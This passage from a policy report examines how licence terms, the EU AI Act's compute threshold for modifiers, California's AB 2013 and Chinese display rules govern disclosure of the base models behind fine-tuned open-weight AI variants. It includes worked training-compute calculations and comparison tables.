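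Meta and Google wrote their terms as agreements that people accept by using the model, so the terms might hold as contracts even without copyright. But a contract binds the people who agreed to it. If Northgate had fine-tuned an older Gemma model and published it under Apache 2.0 without mentioning Gemma, Pennyweight, which downloaded it in good faith, would have a strong argument that it never accepted Google's terms. Chae and colleagues note that US courts have generally been sceptical of online terms that people could reach only through a link and had no real notice of. This is presumably why Google requires every distributor to pass on its restrictions. Once one publisher leaves them out, Google may have a claim against that publisher but a much weaker one against everybody who gets the model downstream.

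A policy outside the licence is even weaker. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues found no reference to it in the model cards or licence terms. They argue that Apache 2.0 grants rights too broad to allow extra limits on use. They propose licences designed for open models and a standard "safety card" on which publishers would disclose upstream models and synthetic training data. This would require much more information about a variant's origins than any licence in the table does.

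### When a modifier counts as a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act places documentation duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, a model that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The provider is normally whoever developed the model and put it on the EU market under their own name. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models.

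As an indication of a significant change, the Commission uses a threshold: the modification took more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model. For some dense large language models, meaning ones that use all their weights for every token, the guidelines offer this estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of arithmetic operations, P the number of parameters (weights) and D the number of training tokens. Take a base model of this kind with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

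6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. Now suppose a company like Northgate fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁸) = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

The threshold is 50,000 times the company's total. The company would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach it. Repeated passes count, so three passes over the same data would triple the total but still leave it far below the threshold. Plain quantisation and merging involve no training, so they would also stay far below it, however much they changed the model's answers.

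A modifier may not know how much compute went into the base model. If the modifier can't estimate it either, the guidelines substitute a fixed figure:

| Base model | Threshold for the modification |
|---|---|
| Training compute known or possible to estimate | A third of it |
| Unknown, and the model has systemic risk | A third of 10²⁵, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations |
| Unknown, and the model has no systemic risk | A third of 10²³, about 3.3 × 10²² operations |

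In the example, the fixed figure is about seven times lower than the true threshold. If a base developer keeps its training compute secret, a modifier can therefore become a provider after training on about 700 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. A company that trained on 100 million tokens would still be nearly 7,000 times below the lower threshold.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking". Composer 2 would probably meet it, since Cursor says its later training used about three times as much compute as training the base model. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, notes that the guidelines don't settle whether several small modifications by one company add up. The firm advises companies to keep a running total.

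### What a provider then has to disclose

A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification. The European Commission lists technical documentation, which regulators can request, and separate documentation for companies that build the model into their products. The modifier also needs a copyright compliance policy and has to publish a summary of the training content, but both cover only the data used in the modification. If the base model has systemic risk, however, the modifier takes on the full duties to assess and reduce that risk.

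Orrick reports that the template for the public summary covers information about modified or fine-tuned models. The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that companies can sign to show compliance, includes a documentation form with an entry for "model dependencies", where signatories list the general-purpose models they modified. The completed form goes to regulators and business customers, but a person who downloads the model has no right to see it.

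Publishers of open models don't have to prepare either set of documentation if the licence is truly free and open-source and the weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless the model has systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary. The exemption exists partly because the Act treats such models as already transparent, but a publisher can release all of this without disclosing the base model, method or recipe. The Commission acknowledges this problem for data, which is why it kept the public summary.

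Under the guidelines, the exemption also doesn't cover models whose licences forbid commercial use or require extra permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama 4 licence requires such permission above 700 million monthly users, so a publisher who passes on those terms probably can't claim the exemption. A publisher who wrongly relabels the variant as Apache 2.0 would appear to qualify. Hobbyists may fall outside the rules, because a model counts as being on the market only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity.

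The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but models on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The one-third threshold isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The burden on modifiers and the gap in the documentation

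In its published answers to questions about the guidelines, the European Commission defends the high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". If every fine-tune made its publisher a provider, a student who trained an adapter over a weekend and offered it commercially could face the same kinds of duties as Google. Most such publishers would probably ignore the law, and regulators would receive many documents about models that hardly anyone uses.

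Orrick objects that perhaps nobody has to update the documentation when a modification falls below the threshold. The modifier isn't a provider, and the original developer seems to remain responsible by default. But the developer may not know that the variant exists, and the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell it anything. Yet Orrick notes that fine-tuning on new data can give a model different biases and risks.

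The controlled comparisons support this objection. Training adapters on school maths problems took a tiny fraction of the compute that the EU would count as significant, yet it noticeably weakened refusals in two small models. Compute is easy to calculate and roughly tracks how much a model could have learned, but it's a poor guide to whether the model's behaviour has changed in a way users care about.

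Orrick suggests that original developers use contracts to require modifiers to report their changes and submit to audits. That could work between two companies, but an open model's licence might no longer count as free and open-source if it included such conditions, and the developer would then lose its exemption.

The Commission's argument is convincing as a reason to exempt small modifiers from full documentation, but much weaker as a reason to exempt them from naming the base model and the method. Naming these takes two lines of metadata, and Hugging Face already has fields for them. Under the guidelines, a modifier must provide either several documents or nothing. Requiring a short statement from everyone below the threshold would close most of the gap that Orrick describes.

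### California, China and public buyers

California takes nearly the opposite approach to the EU on small modifications. Its law AB 2013, passed in 2024, applies to anyone who substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use. Substantial modification includes fine-tuning that materially changes the system's function or performance, with no minimum amount of compute. The developer must post a summary of its training data online. If Northgate offered Tenancy-8B to Californians, it would have to describe its tenancy questions but not name Qwen3-8B or the method. A separate California law on the most advanced models hardly affects variants. Chae and colleagues give its threshold as 10²⁶ operations, about 140 times the compute of the base model in the worked example.

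China requires something closer to a base-model entry. A 2024 notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, requires an app built on a registered generative model to display that model's name and registration number, either prominently or on the product's details page. Users of a hosted product would then see a name without intercepting network traffic. But the registered model can itself be a modified version of another model, in which case the displayed name might not identify the original.

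| Rule | Base model | Method | Recipe | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, modifier below the threshold | No | No | No | Nobody |
| EU, above the threshold, closed model | Yes, on the Code's form | Yes | Yes, for the modification | Regulators and business customers; the public gets a data summary |
| EU, above the threshold, exempt open model | In the public summary | No | Summary of the new data | The public |
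| California, AB 2013 | No | No | Summary of the data | The public |
| China, display notice | The registered model | No | No | Users of the app |

Public buyers can demand more than any of these laws, as South Korea's ministry did when it required newly initialised weights in its national competition. But an agency that wants to ban "DeepSeek models" has to decide what the ban covers. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Llama-70B from Meta's weights, while the Japanese company Rakuten almost certainly made Rakuten AI 3.0 from DeepSeek's. A ban based on the publisher would exclude only the first model, and a ban based on inherited weights would exclude only the second. If the agency is worried about customer data reaching DeepSeek's servers, it can avoid that by running either model on its own computers. If it's worried about political bias or hidden behaviour, it may want to exclude both, but to identify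 the second it would need to know the base model, which Rakuten left off the model card.
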